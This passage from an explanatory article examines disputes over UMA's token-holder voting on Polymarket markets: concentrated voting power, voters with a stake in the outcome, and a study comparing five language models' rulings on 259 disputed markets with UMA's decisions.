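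- In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace with Iran was stuck over whether an interim agreement met a requirement for "permanent" peace, as Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*.

The rules of another market, on government spending cuts, required voters to rely on a particular website. Protos reports that the website showed enough cuts for a "yes", but that its figures were false. Voters had to choose between following the rules and giving the accurate answer. Clearer instructions in advance might remove this kind of conflict, but a more knowledgeable panel wouldn't.

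Many people also object to who votes. Each token carries one vote, and *SoK* (2025) found that the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of votes. The top 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a decision. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Mint, found that in nearly one in five disputes over the previous year, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. UMA's foundation said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation.

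A voter who has bet on "yes" in a disputed market profits from a "yes" ruling whether or not it is correct. One voter who made such bets defended the practice to the Journal, arguing that voters with nothing at stake spend five minutes on a case at most, while those with bets have a reason to study it. He has a point about effort, since careful research takes time and somebody has to pay for it.

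UMA penalises voters only for being in the minority. This gives them a reason to predict how others will vote, just as verifiers whose bonds depend on biased appeals have a reason to predict those appeals. In clear cases the truth is the Schelling point, but it may not be if a few large holders are known to favour a different answer. *SoK* also warns that successful attacks could lower the token's price, making further attacks cheaper, and it lists formal guarantees for such votes as an open question.

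Token holders' votes aren't always final, either. *SoK* describes an administrator's account that could overrule a defective vote, and Mint reports that Polymarket has occasionally overruled UMA. Polymarket is also reducing its dependence on UMA. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) describes a new system that can use other sources to settle markets and is tentatively due to apply to new markets from 2 November 2026.

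AI models are a possible replacement for the voters. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* gave five models 259 disputed markets that UMA had resolved. The models could search the web, but only for information available before UMA's decision. Each model answered three times, and its most common answer counted.

| Model | Agreement with UMA | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
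| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

The study treats UMA's ruling as the correct answer, so a model that read the rules more carefully than the voters in the Zelenskyy case and answered "yes" would have been marked wrong. When a model agreed with UMA, both could have been wrong. The models may also have found news reports or market prices that showed how the vote was likely to go. The paper doesn't report how often a fixed answer, such as always choosing "no", would have matched UMA's decisions.

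A better test would use disputes in which the facts became clear later, and score both the models and UMA against those facts. This would work for questions about whether something happened, but it wouldn't have settled the Strategy dispute, because both sides could see in the company's filing when it had sold the bitcoin.
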